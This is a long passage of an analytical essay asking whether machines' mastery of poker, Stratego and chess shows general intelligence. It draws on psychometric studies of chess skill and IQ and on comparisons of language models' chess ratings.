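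Similar reasoning shows how often the caller should call. A bluff of b into a pot of p wins p if the caller folds and loses b if the caller calls, so it breaks even when the caller calls with probability p/(p + b), or half the time for a pot-sized bet.

Suppose the pot and the bet are both $100 and the bettor has the strong hand half the time. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller will fold to every bet and the bettor will average $50. If the bettor bluffs with every weak hand, the caller will always call, so the bettor will make $200 with each strong hand and lose $100 with each weak one, which again averages $50. If the bettor bluffs with half of the weak hands, one bet in three is a bluff and the bettor averages $75, whatever the caller does. In *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, the bettor has the strong hand only a quarter of the time and should bluff with one weak hand in six,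 but one bet in three is still a bluff.

Real poker has several rounds of betting and many strengths of hand, so nobody can work it out on paper like this. But a program that minimises regret will learn to bluff without anyone telling it to, because a player that never bluffs wins less money than it could.

### Reading people

A poker program can win with little insight into its opponents, although many players say that the game is about reading people. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), players could communicate with Libratus only through the size and timing of their bets. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by its developers Brown and Sandholm, explains that, to a first approximation, Libratus also didn't try to find and exploit each opponent's mistakes. A program that tries to exploit an opponent's habits becomes exploitable itself, because the opponent may change those habits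 at any moment.

Libratus did learn from the professionals in one respect, by using their bets to find where its strategy needed work. Each night it took bet sizes that they had often used and that its own strategy had treated only roughly, and it computed better replies to them. The new replies were meant to hold up against any opponent, so they were not tailored to these four.

*AI Finds A Way* describes learning poker as implicitly modelling other players. This is true in a limited sense, because self-play produces an opponent with a strategy for every hand it might hold. That opponent represents what a competent player could do, but it contains no information about whether the person across the table is tired or angry.

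Reading people is still a skill in poker, because a player who notices that an opponent folds too often will win more from them than an equilibrium strategy does. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm wrote that techniques for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with people, except in small games. People were therefore better at this part of poker when programs overtook them. This matters a good deal for premise 3, because a program can win without the ability to judge others, which may account for much of a human champion's success at the same table.

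### From two-player limit poker to six players

In 1997, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. Combining equivalent hands left them with about 1.38 × 10^13 information sets. They ran a faster variant of regret minimisation on 200 computers for 68.5 days, equivalent to about 900 years on a single processor core.

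The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is its average loss to the best possible counter-strategy. To explain why they call the game solved, the researchers imagine someone playing that counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. Because of the luck of the cards, the results of those 61 million hands might still not show that Cepheus was imperfect. No match against people could provide this kind of evidence, because the exploitability figure covers every possible opponent.

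A poker program can do better against strong opponents while becoming more vulnerable to an opponent who finds the right weakness, so match results can be a poor guide to exploitability. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compared Cepheus with older programs. The 2008 version of Hyperborean lost 22.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, and the 2009 version lost only 18.9. Yet Hyperborean's exploitability rose from 267 to 441 between those versions. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

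Two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for the same treatment. Libratus first solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes, which gave it a rough plan called a blueprint. Later in each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation. To avoid creating new weaknesses, it constrained this strategy so that the opponent would be roughly no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards they held. In a small test game, this kind of recalculation cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119.

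Libratus won its match by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, which at $100 per big blind is the $14.70 given earlier. If the hands were independent, a program only as good as the professionals would do this well about once in 5,000 matches.

With six players, the minimax guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm use a game about lemonade stands to show why. Several sellers each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller picks a different one, two may end up side by side. A player in such a game can follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly, because the others may be following a different equilibrium.

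Pluribus used regret minimisation anyway. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing. During play it searched only part of the way ahead, and it allowed for each player to continue in any of four styles, such as folding or raising more often. Allowing for these styles kept it from making the mistake in the rock-paper-scissors example, where the program treated the opponent's strategy as fixed.

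The evidence for Pluribus's strength comes entirely from play. At tables with five professionals, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. That is a high rate for this form of poker, but a break-even program would do as well about once in 36 attempts. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time, either Chris Ferguson or one other player, and won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the experiments make a good case that Pluribus was better than the professionals, though the case for Libratus is stronger.

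### Beyond poker

There are only 1,326 possible two-card hold'em hands, so a program can track all of them. In Stratego, an opponent's pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), but the best human players remained ahead.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that overtook them. It has a separate neural network that learns during self-play to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before a move, the program draws plausible arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays out the candidate moves under each and adjusts its strategy. It won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles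 than anyone else. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training cost only a few thousand dollars.

AI has also beaten the top-ranked human at a chess variant with hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so a player may have to consider a million or more possible positions. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes a program, Obscuro, that won 16–4 against that player while running on ordinary consumer hardware. Obscuro has to randomize its moves to stay unpredictable, but only a little. In a 1,000-game match, the standard version, which randomizes among at most three moves, scored 70% against a version that randomized more freely.

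The newest of these results is in Generals.io, an online war game in which both players move at the same time and see only the cells near their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. At first the program played randomly and almost never found the enemy base, so the researchers started the two bases close together and moved them apart as it improved. The trained program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

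These results show that machines can succeed even when some information is hidden. But each program learned or searched using an exact simulator. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

### Is poker like real life?

In a conversation that Bowling and colleagues quote, von Neumann contrasts chess with real life, which he says consists of "bluffing, of little tactics of deception" and of guessing what others expect. Poker has these features, which chess lacks, in common with bargaining and war.

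But a poker player's uncertainty is unusually well defined. The hidden cards come from a known deck of 52, so the player can list every hand the opponent might hold and work out how likely each one is. The stakes are known too, and one player's loss is the other's gain. By contrast, when two firms negotiate a contract, each may be unsure what the other wants, and a good agreement can leave both better off.

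In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a small world as one in which people can list in advance all the relevant states of affairs, the available acts and the consequences of each act in each state. Later writers call a world large when nobody can draw up such a list. Small worlds can still be difficult, and Savage remarked that nobody can completely plan even a game of chess.

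A poker player who doesn't know whether the opponent has the ace of spades faces uncertainty within a small world. A couple who opened a restaurant in 2019 faced a different kind. They may have thought carefully about rents, rivals and the price of fish, but very few people considered the possibility of a pandemic, and people who hadn't thought of it could not have given it a probability.

Even poker becomes a larger world in an ordinary card room, where someone may have marked the deck or two players may be signalling to each other. The organisers of the matches kept such things out, so Libratus and Pluribus played only in the small world inside poker, and their victories are evidence about how well machines handle uncertainty there. The matches didn't test how well machines judge what nobody has foreseen. That doesn't show that people judge it better, since they often cope badly with large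 worlds.

A defender of the argument can reply that people use equilibrium methods outside games. Bowling and colleagues mention systems for airport checkpoints, air marshal schedules and coast guard patrols, and Brown and Sandholm add auctions and cybersecurity.

The same methods apply to a guard who can watch only one of two gates. Suppose an intruder gains 3 by getting through gate A unguarded, 1 by getting through gate B unguarded, and nothing at a guarded gate. If the guard always watches A, the intruder goes to B and gains 1. If the guard tosses a coin to choose a gate, the intruder goes to A and gains 1.5 on average. At equilibrium, the guard is unpredictable in the right proportions, as a poker player is when bluffing, and chooses at random each day with a three-in-four chance of watching A. This holds the intruder to an average of 0.75 at either gate.

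Auctions work similarly, though they are usually not zero-sum. Suppose two people submit sealed bids and the higher bidder pays their own bid. If each person's private value for the item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, then in equilibrium both bid half of what the item is worth to them. With three bidders, each bids two thirds.

The reply is right that the methods carry over, and the benefits can be large. But somebody first has to turn the situation into a small world by deciding which gates count, how much harm a break-in would do and how many people will bid. The guard's schedule is the best possible for two gates, but if there is also a tunnel, the schedule may be of little use, and further calculation with the same two gates won't reveal that.

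## What game strength says about intelligence in people

Premise 2 of the argument from games is that mastery of chess, Go or poker is a sign of high general intelligence in people. Psychologists have been testing this for chess since the 1920s, when three researchers in Moscow found that eight grandmasters did no better than non-players on tests of general intelligence and visual memory. Larger studies have since found a link between chess skill and intelligence, but it is much weaker than the game's reputation suggests.

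### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every kind of mental test. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better at spotting the rule in a row of shapes and remembering a long string of digits, although these tasks seem to have little in common.

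Psychologists express such links as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together along a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of the positive correlations between mental tests. In Spearman's simplest model, each test's correlation with g is called its loading, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a shapes test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

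Real tests fit this model only roughly, because similar tests correlate more strongly than it predicts. Psychologists therefore also distinguish several broad abilities, such as short-term memory and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). These abilities have g in common, and a full IQ test estimates it closely.

The general factor, g, describes how people differ but does not explain why. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) lists general problem-solving strategies, connections between brain regions, and genes among the possible causes. There may be no single cause, since abilities could also help each other develop. The general factor also does not imply that each person is equally good at everything, and many people have a poor memory and an excellent vocabulary. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, researchers would find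 no g, even though people could still think.

### Chess

The most thorough test of premise 2 is *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) went through 2,287 articles and found 19 studies that had measured both, with 1,779 participants in all. Chess skill correlated about equally with each of four broad cognitive abilities.

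| Ability | Typical test | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | completing a pattern of shapes | 0.24 |
| Short-term memory | repeating a series of digits | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | comparing strings of letters quickly | 0.24 |
| Acquired knowledge | vocabulary and general information | 0.22 |

The average correlation here was 0.24. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in chess skill that goes along with each of these abilities, about 6%. When the researchers sorted the tests by content instead, chess skill correlated most with numerical ability (0.35), less with verbal ability (0.19) and least with visuospatial ability (0.13). The low visuospatial figure is surprising because people associate chess with picturing moves in the mind.

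Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later corrected a mistake in how they had adjusted the sample sizes. The average correlation fell slightly, to 0.22. The results for fluid reasoning and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those for speed and acquired knowledge did not.

Only six results in the meta-analysis used full IQ scores, and their average correlation with chess skill was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. That average depends heavily on one group of elite young players, in which those with higher IQs tended to be weaker at chess. Without that group, it rises to 0.24, in line with the other results in the meta-analysis.

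Other activities have stronger links with mental tests than chess does. Hambrick and colleagues give an average correlation of about 0.50 between cognitive ability and performance in job training. In *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, players' ranks in a video game correlated at 0.44 with a test of matrix reasoning. This is a single study with a wide margin of error (0.24 to 0.60), but it does not support the idea that chess skill is an especially good sign of intelligence.

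### What a correlation of 0.24 predicts

Suppose a chess player is 3 standard deviations above average, which would make them stronger than about 99.9% of players. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and on an IQ scale it is 15 points.) If the relation is linear, the best prediction for the player's fluid reasoning is the correlation times the distance from the average:

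0.24 × 3 = 0.72.

The player should therefore be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in fluid reasoning, or 11 points on an IQ scale. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of players this strong would be below average in fluid reasoning, and only about 1% would be as exceptional at reasoning as they are at chess.

In this example, "average" means the average of the people in the studies, most of whom played chess. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests. If the general population averages 100, that would put the typical chess player at about 107 and the exceptional one at about 118. In the five studies in the meta-analysis that reported full IQ scores, the average was 120.5, which would put the exceptional player at about 131. On either figure, an exceptional chess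 player is probably brighter than most people, but much further above them in chess than in reasoning.

Not every comparison finds a clear gap between players and non-players. *The effect of chess on cognition* compared 19 players with 19 other people on 27 measures and found a significant difference on only one, about as many as chance would produce. But a study this small would often miss a real gap of half a standard deviation.

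The prediction is also less reliable for champions than for ordinary players. Ratings in the meta-analysis ranged from 1,311 to 2,607, so applying the formula to a world champion extends a straight line beyond the data. There is some evidence that the line flattens. Hambrick and colleagues give corrected results in which fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.33 among unranked players and only 0.10 among ranked ones. With the lower figure, a player 3 standard deviations above the ranked average in chess skill would be expected to be only 0.3 standard deviations above it in fluid reasoning.

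The psychologist Anders Ericsson had predicted such a decline. He argued that general ability helps beginners, but that experts gradually come to rely on specialised skills instead. The meta-analysis can't confirm this, because its ranked and unranked players also differed in age and in how researchers measured their skill. The ranked players were mostly adults, who were measured by their ratings, while the unranked players were mostly children, who took a chess test.

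The correlation among ranked players may also be lower because their ratings vary less. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it is a poor predictor of who is best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. The ranked chess players' ratings had an average standard deviation of 148, compared with 200 in the rating system as a whole. The standard correction for this raises a correlation of 0.10 only to about 0.13, so the narrower spread probably explains little of the difference. However, the correction can't account for people who found chess too hard and never got a rating.

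### Go and poker

The evidence for Go is thinner, and some of it points the other way. The largest study that Hambrick and colleagues discuss, by Masunaga and Horn in 2001, tested 263 players from beginners to professionals. Fluid reasoning correlated at 0.27 with choosing good moves in set positions but had almost no relation to the players' official ranks. This is odd, because performance on the set positions correlated strongly with rank, at 0.71. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the set positions were unfamiliar, whereas in a real game a skilled player can steer towards positions they know.

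For *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 17 Korean experts with an average age of 17 who had been training for more than twelve years. Their average IQ was 93, compared with 101 for 16 novices. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would still appear about 6% of the time. The experts also had slightly less schooling. These results don't justify concluding that Go experts are less intelligent than other people, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reaching a high level takes an exceptional IQ.

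Even measuring skill is difficult in poker. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, used records of online games and found that skill outweighs luck only over about 1,500 hands or more. Meinz, Hambrick and colleagues (2012), in *Roles of domain knowledge and working memory capacity in components of skill*, avoided this problem by separately testing how well 155 participants remembered poker hands and how well they judged the strength of a hand. The participants also took tests of poker knowledge and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it.

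Poker knowledge accounted for about 36% of the variation in these skills, and working memory for another 7%. Working memory mattered as much for people who knew a lot about poker as for those who knew little, so there was no sign here that expertise replaces general ability. But the participants were undergraduates, and nobody seems to have run a comparable study on professionals like those who played Libratus.

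Premise 2 is therefore true only in a weak form. Chess players do better than other people on mental tests, and stronger players do slightly better than weaker ones. The evidence doesn't establish even that much about the best Go and poker players.

### Remembered patterns

Something other than general ability must explain most of the difference between players. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters noticed the best moves sooner than good amateurs did, though they did not look much further ahead. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

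In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how well chess players remember positions. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions with about 25 pieces for five seconds each. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the beginner.

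So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that strong players store familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. A castled king with its three pawns takes up four places in a beginner's memory but only one in a master's. Chunks also help with choosing moves, because a familiar pattern can bring to mind the moves that usually work there. Sala and Gobet estimate that an expert knows tens of thousands of chunks.

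Later work changed some of the details. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled many experiments and found that strong players remember slightly more than weak ones even from random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Players also remembered more chunks from real games than short-term memory should hold. Gobet and Simon therefore suggested that experts also store larger patterns, called templates, with slots for the details that vary from game to game.

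The main finding has held up. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, a study of 25 rated players, the size of the largest chunks players recalled from real games accounted for 22% of the variation in their ratings. Chunks from random positions did not predict ratings. Experts' memory advantage also seems limited to chess. The editorial *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* reports that experts consistently beat novices at remembering chessboards but not faces or scenes.

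Learning tens of thousands of patterns is still a considerable achievement, and people with high general ability may learn them faster. That would fit the stronger correlation among unranked players, most of whom were still learning. But these patterns are of little use outside chess, so a grandmaster who starts to study law has to learn a new set.

### Does chess make people smarter?

Chess skill could also be a sign of intelligence because learning chess increases intelligence. Many schools teach chess in the hope that it will improve concentration and problem-solving, and so help with mathematics. This would be an example of far transfer, in which training in one field improves performance in an unrelated one. The correlations between chess skill and mental ability can't establish whether chess has this effect, because they would look much the same if intelligent people were more likely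 to take up chess and keep playing.

Experiments with schoolchildren at first suggested that learning chess might improve academic and cognitive skills. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* pooled 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who didn't. The chess groups did better by about a third of a standard deviation overall, and by slightly more in mathematics.

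However, most of these studies compared chess with no special activity. Children may work harder for a while because they are enjoying something new, or because they and their teachers expect it to help. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, which does another enjoyable activity. Sala and Gobet found only one chess study with such a group, and its effect was just 0.10 standard deviations. Research on music lessons, where more studies had active controls, suggests how much this matters. Children who learned music did better by 0.25 standard deviations than children who did nothing special, but by only 0.03 than children who did another activity.

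The largest trial of chess lessons took place in England in the 2013–14 school year. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, it involved 4,009 pupils in 100 schools. Pupils in the chess schools had 30 hours of lessons with an experienced player, usually in place of subjects such as music or physical education. *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that the lessons improved test scores in mathematics, reading or science.

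Critics have pointed out that the pupils took these tests a year after the lessons ended, so the trial could have missed a short-lived benefit. About half of them also scored above 75% in mathematics, which left limited room for improvement. And the pupils had only 30 hours of lessons, while a master spends years on the game, so the trial can't rule out wider effects from long practice. Still, Sala and Gobet found that people who trained in chess, music or memory got better at what they practised, while gains elsewhere mostly disappeared in the better experiments. The most likely explanation for the correlation is that brighter people take up chess and do well at it somewhat more often.

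### Does the correlation carry over to machines?

The link between game skill and general ability holds among people with similar brains and broadly similar upbringings, but Premise 3 applies it to programs. People learn chess with the same brain they use for everything else, so someone who learns it unusually fast is likely to be quick at other things too. A chess program need not have any abilities besides chess.

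People who are fast and accurate at arithmetic tend to do well on other mental tests. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any of them but can't attempt the other tests, so its skill at arithmetic isn't evidence of general intelligence. This doesn't refute the correlation, which psychologists found by studying people.

Among specialist programs, scores on different tests would be negatively correlated. Imagine ten programs and ten tests, where each program gets full marks on its own test and zero on the other nine. The correlation between any two tests is then −1/9, or about −0.11. Someone who learned that one of these programs was excellent at chess should become slightly less confident that it could translate French, because each program does well on only one test.

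A defender of the argument can reply that general-purpose models are different because each can take many kinds of test, so researchers can look for a general factor among them, as Spearman did among schoolchildren. In an early study reported in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A general factor summarised much of this pattern, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or just how much the models had learned.

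By 2026 it was common to give a model a single overall score. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scores about 129, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 161. Such an index is useful only if results on the different tests are correlated, since otherwise a model's overall score would be a poor guide to how it will do on any particular test. The index by itself doesn't prove that the results are correlated, because anyone can combine unrelated results into a single score.

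The correlations among models may also have a simple cause. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training data, so their scores on many tests rise together. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary in children aged 5 to 15 for a similar reason, because both increase with age. Among models of the same size and date, the correlations could be much weaker. This possibility matters for judging whether models have something like general intelligence. It matters less for predicting how a model will do on a new test, since even shoe size is a reasonable guide to a child's vocabulary if nothing else is known about the child.

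So the reply is right that one score can be informative about a general-purpose model, at least when scores on that test rise and fall with scores on other tests. Chess may or may not be such a test for language models, and a developer could weaken any link by training a model specially on chess. But the reply doesn't help the argument from games, because the programs in premise 1 are not general-purpose models. Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Libratus couldn't have taken most of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used, so correlations among models that can take those tests are not evidence about what else the three programs could do.

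## Narrow skill and broad ability in machines

If premise 3 held for skill at games, the machines that play best would also tend to do the most other things. By late 2026, specialist programs and general-purpose models had both played enough chess to be compared. The strongest chess programs can only play chess, and general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of other tasks, play at the level of strong amateurs.

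### A general method is not a general program

DeepMind presented AlphaZero as a general algorithm, and it was general in that Silver and colleagues used the same search and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. The only setting they changed was the random noise that made the program explore during training, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. But they trained a separate network for each game. Plaat adds that people designed the network's input and output layers by hand for each game, and that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

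"AlphaZero" refers to both a training method and the three programs trained with it, and only the method is general. A music teacher's method may work as well for the violin as for the piano, but a pupil who has used it to learn only the piano still can't play the violin. The method's generality matters for forecasts, because a method that works for three games will probably work for a fourth. But the argument from games is about how smart the winning systems are, and each of them could play only one game.

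DeepMind trained a new AlphaZero from scratch even for small changes to the rules of chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tested nine variants of chess with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who wanted livelier games. One variant bans castling, another limits pawns to one square at a time, and a third lets players capture their own pieces. Training for each variant took a million steps of 4,096 positions, or about 4.1 billion positions.

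When a rule of chess changes, a person can keep almost everything they know about the game and work out what the new rule affects. The grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones did not have to relearn chess to play a match without castling in London in December 2019. Similarly, a player may normally avoid putting a knight where a pawn could advance two squares and attack it and another knight at once. If told that pawns can now move only one square, the player can see that this danger is gone.

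The ordinary chess network, combined with a search that followed the new rules, might have played some of the variants quite well, so the retraining doesn't prove that it would have failed at them. The researchers retrained because they wanted near-perfect play under every set of rules, so that they could compare the games fairly. Starting again also took little time. Tomašev and colleagues write that AlphaZero can simulate the equivalent of decades of human play within a day. A machine that learns this fast has much less need than a person to carry knowledge over from one game to the next.

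Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested whether a program could cope with a changed game. In Breakout, an old Atari game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers trained a program on the standard layout with A3C, a leading learning method of the time, then raised the paddle a few pixels and tested the program without further training. It averaged 0.6 points per game, and a version that also received information about the objects on the screen averaged 11. The researchers' own program, which learned how objects affect one another, averaged 41 with the higher paddle and 36 on the standard layout.

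This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The A3C program had trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at 60 frames per second. Its score on the standard layout is unknown, so it may have been a poor player. And since the researchers' own program did adapt, narrowness is a feature of particular programs, not of machines in general. Still, a program that plays Breakout well has to be tested to see whether it can manage with a slightly higher paddle, while we would assume that a person who plays well could.

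### General-purpose models at chess, poker and Werewolf

General-purpose models have the opposite profile. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, where these models play each other. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes the opening event as a knockout between eight models, with matches of up to four games. The models received only text and had no tools, and no software checked that their moves were legal.

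OpenAI's o3 won. Since a few knockout games prove little, the organisers also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that o3 earned an estimated human rating of 1,686 in these matches, about the level of an ordinary club player, and that Grok 4 was second at 1,395. An engine needs an estimated rating of 3,000 to enter the leading computer championship, and Chessdom had recently reported that Stockfish had passed 3,700.

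In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others, the villagers, try to identify them through discussion and votes. Libratus could not have entered, because the players do everything in ordinary language. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led at both chess and Werewolf. In Werewolf, they noticed when a player's votes contradicted that player's claims. Their lead at two such different games slightly supports premise 3, at least among general-purpose models.

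The poker event was a tournament in two-player no-limit hold'em, the game in which Libratus had beaten professionals nine years earlier. But Game Arena's models play only one another, so its rankings can't show how any of them would do against a professional or Libratus.

A public chess leaderboard allows a rough comparison between language models and people. On chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, models play each other and a few programs with known ratings on the chess site Lichess. These include versions of Maia, which imitates human players of a given level, and a program that moves at random. By mid-November 2026, the ratings included the following:

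| Model | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1,334 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1,963 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1,867 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2,243 | 13 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is rated about 900 points above o3, which came out nineteen months earlier. The list did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games, so its true level could be anywhere from about 2,040 to 2,450. The site estimates that its rating is equivalent to roughly 2,130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. A player at that level would expect to score a little under 2% of the points against a champion rated 2,840, who would have almost no chance against Stockfish. The creator of chessbenchllm also predicts that the models would do worse against people,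 who are better at finding and exploiting their systematic weaknesses.

The gap has narrowed a good deal but has not closed. GPT-6 Astra shows the contrast between broad ability and skill at chess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model handles unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people once it has figured out how they work. Yet its chess rating converts to about 1,760, which many club players exceed. A free chess app on a phone would beat it easily, so judging general intelligence by chess would mean ranking the app above GPT-6 Astra.

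The same example shows that general-purpose models could be very intelligent even if they play only moderate chess. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) says they are "barely at the novice level". Even if that were true of their chess, it would reveal little about their mathematical ability.

Chess ratings don't track general ability closely even among language models. Most of the models near the top of chessbenchllm's list are recent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1,643, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, is rated 1,587. GPT-5.5 on its extra-high effort setting is rated 501, far below the older GPT-5.1 at 1,430. Differences in the amount of chess in the models' training data may explain some of this.

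### Why the ratings disagree

*ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's Claude of results from the benchmark of that name, rates the best model of July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1,149, whereas chessbenchllm rates the same model at 2,178. The two ratings are not on the same scale. If they were, the gap between them would mean that the higher-rated player was expected to take 99.7% of the points against the lower-rated one, yet both ratings are for the same model.

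Two rating lists can have different zero points, as human and engine ratings do. But that can't fully explain the differences between lists, because the gaps between models also change. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested three models against eight engines and tied their ratings to Lichess, as chessbenchllm does. These are the results at high effort.

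| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 2,178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 1,587 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 735 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly the same rating on both lists, but Luna's ratings differ by more than a thousand points. Some of this difference is luck, because each model played only 32 games in one test and between 14 and 23 in the other. The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers, can also affect the rating. At the next higher setting, Luna's rating on chessbenchllm is 1,585.

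Another cause is the harness, the software around a model in a test, which controls the model's input, memory and tools. On chessbenchllm, a model receives a text diagram of the board, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. If it makes an illegal move, it may try once more, and a second illegal move loses the game. With a harness that showed only the list of moves, the model would have to work out the position from that list, as in blindfold chess.

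The test setup strongly affects how often language models make illegal chess moves. According to *ChessBench*, Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when it was given a list of them. The summary concludes that language models do not track the board adequately. But on chessbenchllm, which provides the board but no list of legal moves, every version of Claude Opus made a legal move on the first attempt at least 85% of the time. The 8% figure must depend heavily on the conditions of that test, so it can't support such a general conclusion.

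Models look better on chess puzzles than in whole games. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with a single best move. A program generated them from new games, so a model can't have seen them in training. The program left out positions where the best move was an obvious capture. When the test appeared in December 2025, the best score was below 40%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%.

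Epoch also gave five human players 20 of the puzzles each. Two of them, rated 2,400 and 2,035, got 75% right, and the others scored between 40% and 50%. These puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, as AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average. With only 20 puzzles, a score of 75% is compatible with a true success rate from about 50% to 90%. A leading model was therefore already within the range of good human players on puzzles in the summer of 2026.

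The contrast is sharper for GPT-5. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), it solved 100% of the puzzles in which a rook or queen gives mate on the back rank and 68% of those that required a defensive move. Yet its rating on chessbenchllm is only 1,085 at medium effort.

A game requires dozens of good moves in a row. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. In 1,000 positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a mistake 86.8% of the time. If mistakes were independent from move to move, its chance of playing forty moves without one would be about 0.3% (0.868 to the power 40). A player who avoids mistakes 97.1% of the time would do so in 31% of games. That player would nearly always beat GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two look similar on a single position.

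### Queen, a language model with an engine's network inside

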